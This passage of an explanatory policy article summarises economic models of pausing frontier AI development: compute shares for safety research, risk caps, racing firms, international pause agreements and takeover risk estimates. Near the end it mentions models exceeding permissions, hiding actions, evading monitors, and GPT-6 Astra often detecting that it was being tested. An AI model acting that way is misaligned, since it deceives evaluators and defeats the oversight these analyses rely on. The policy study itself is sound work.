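The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. The company needs 17.2 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If the research is only half as productive, the company needs about 34 months and can't keep both promises under any rule. To keep both, the research must be at least about 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30).

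Even that is too generous, since a company also needs compute to develop its models. Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research. Compute quadruples in that year, so the company can then follow the full-speed schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and put the rest into safety. Under this plan, both promises hold if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

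### 75% against 8%

At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. The risk at full speed in the original scenario is 75%, but Gan assumes a different productivity for that figure, at which the plan would leave a risk of only 2%.

Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and the loss looks small only because compute grows so fast that most of the value arrives near the end. A company is unlikely to survive 30 months without customers unless a government or very patient investors funded it.

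Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promises. If a regulator could rule out that this research is less productive than assumed, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its compute. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, and the remaining risk would be about 8%.

The 18 months, the 75%, the 40% and the year's lead are all judgments from the AI Futures Project's example, not measurements. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause reproduces the fall in risk from 75% to 40%. Because the model assumes that delay makes AI safer, it cannot be evidence for that claim, but it can be used to work out what else would have to be true if the assumption were right.

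Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a 25% estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers. If a catastrophe would also end the services, then judged by services alone, a 13% loss is worth accepting only if the plan reduces the risk by about 13 percentage points or more. At 75% the plan easily meets that threshold, but at 5–10% it would need a further justification, such as the lives it would save.

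### Which rule uses the time best

Gan also compares simpler rules. In this table, full speed carries a 75% risk in both cases. The last rule causes no delay, and each of the others delays development by at most a year.

| Rule | What auditors must observe | Risk if safety research is as productive as assumed | Risk if it is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | How the company uses its compute, and its published safety research | 16% | 60% |
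| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | That capability research has stopped and safety compute does safety research | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models | 63% | 69% |
| Lag on models used for research | Which model does the research | 68% | 87% |
| Risk cap | The hazard itself, as assessors judge it | 65% | over 99% |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | How the company uses its compute, and its published safety research | 46% | 68% |

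The cap does badly because it slows the company only late in development, so the company spends the extra months running its most dangerous models. A monthly cap also limits total risk only loosely. At 4.9% a month for 30 months, the total could reach 77%, slightly more than at full speed.

The AI Futures Project prefers late delay because it expects advanced AI to help greatly with safety research. Gan's main scenario assumes that better models don't make safety research more productive. When he instead lets its productivity triple as models improve, the cap lowers the risk by 65 percentage points, slightly more than the 63 points from minimum compute shares. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on whether better models make safety research much more productive. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause depends on the same question.

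### Limits that change as people learn

Gan's regulator has to choose a rule before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study a regulator who can respond to new evidence. In their paper *Technology Speed Limits*, people learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. Expansion can reveal a danger when it is too late to undo it, while waiting postpones the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may not bear all the harm, or it may gain more than its share of the benefits.

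Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". At each date, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how far it would expand the technology, and forbids the company to go further. The limit moves as evidence arrives, and the company faces no penalty for staying below it. If a company cares less about harm than society does and still chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, such as private evidence of danger or the chance to learn something soon.

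They prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's within the model. In a version with a finite number of technology levels, this policy is also the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. That helps answer the concern that a temporary rule will become permanent, though real regulators have motives that the model leaves out. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced, and it includes only one company and no foreign rival.

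Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related conclusion in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024). In their model, society learns about a new technology's dangers over time, and industries that adopt it may be unable to switch back if it proves harmful. Adoption should therefore start slowly and usually speed up as people grow more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption. Their argument concerns adoption across the economy, so it does not cover accidents inside AI companies, such as the July attack.

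### What competitors do in the meantime

A company that slows down alone may achieve little. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between safety and reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Mergers or a cautious public competitor can therefore help in some circumstances.

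Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race in which three competing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. If one rule set the research share that best served all three, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Making each company spend 25% of its compute on safety while they race would lower the risk only to 54%. Gan also argues that the White House accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. These results again rest on the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that companies choose the assumed speed.

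The slower schedule would take 51 months longer than the race, but China might need only a year to catch up. Unless China slows down too, a domestic rule can therefore achieve only part of the delay that would suit the companies themselves.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because about 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from the leader's ideas. If the follower keeps racing, a domestic risk cap or lag on research models makes the leader safer but raises the risk to the world, because both rules slow the leader late in development, when systems are very powerful and the follower can catch up. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

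If both countries pause, each must worry that the other will secretly resume. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. With Gan's invented figures for what each country stands to gain, an agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project's own plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause.

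The benefit of a joint pause also depends heavily on how the race ends. A two-year pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe if the first country to finish can stop the other's AI from causing one. If the second country keeps going until it finishes, with its weaker safety research, the risk is 79%. An agreement would therefore have to cover both the pause and the safety work after it.

### How to tell whether delay is making AI safer

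Compute records measure how much effort a company puts into safety, but not whether its models are becoming less dangerous. Gan's figures could serve as a benchmark for that. If all compute goes to safety research, the hazard at a given capability should fall about 17-fold in a year at the assumed productivity, and about sevenfold at the minimum productivity, which is 69% of the assumed level. At that minimum, the hazard should fall by about three-fifths in the first six months.

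Nobody can observe the hazard directly, but outside evaluators could measure how often a model exceeds its permissions, hides its actions or gets past its monitors. Before a pause, a government could specify how far it expects these rates to fall, then have evaluators repeat the tests during the pause. If the rates hardly changed, the government would have reason to doubt that both promises could hold, and would need to consider a longer delay or a looser cap.

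Good results would be weaker evidence, because companies can train models to pass familiar tests, and GPT-6 Astra often detected that it was being tested. Common failures might also become rarer while the rare, disastrous ones did not. The most useful test would apply methods developed on one model, unchanged, to a stronger one, because Gan's plan depends on early lessons continuing to protect later models. If half of that protection disappeared by the end of development, safety research would have to be slightly more productive than he assumes just to keep both promises.

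If safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares would raise the total risk by about five percentage points because exposure would last longer. A pause at the start would still lower it by about five points in Gan's model, because the first AI model is not very dangerous and companies with more compute would later pass through the dangerous stages faster. But this result assumes that hurrying does not make each step more dangerous, and many supporters of a pause fear most that it does.
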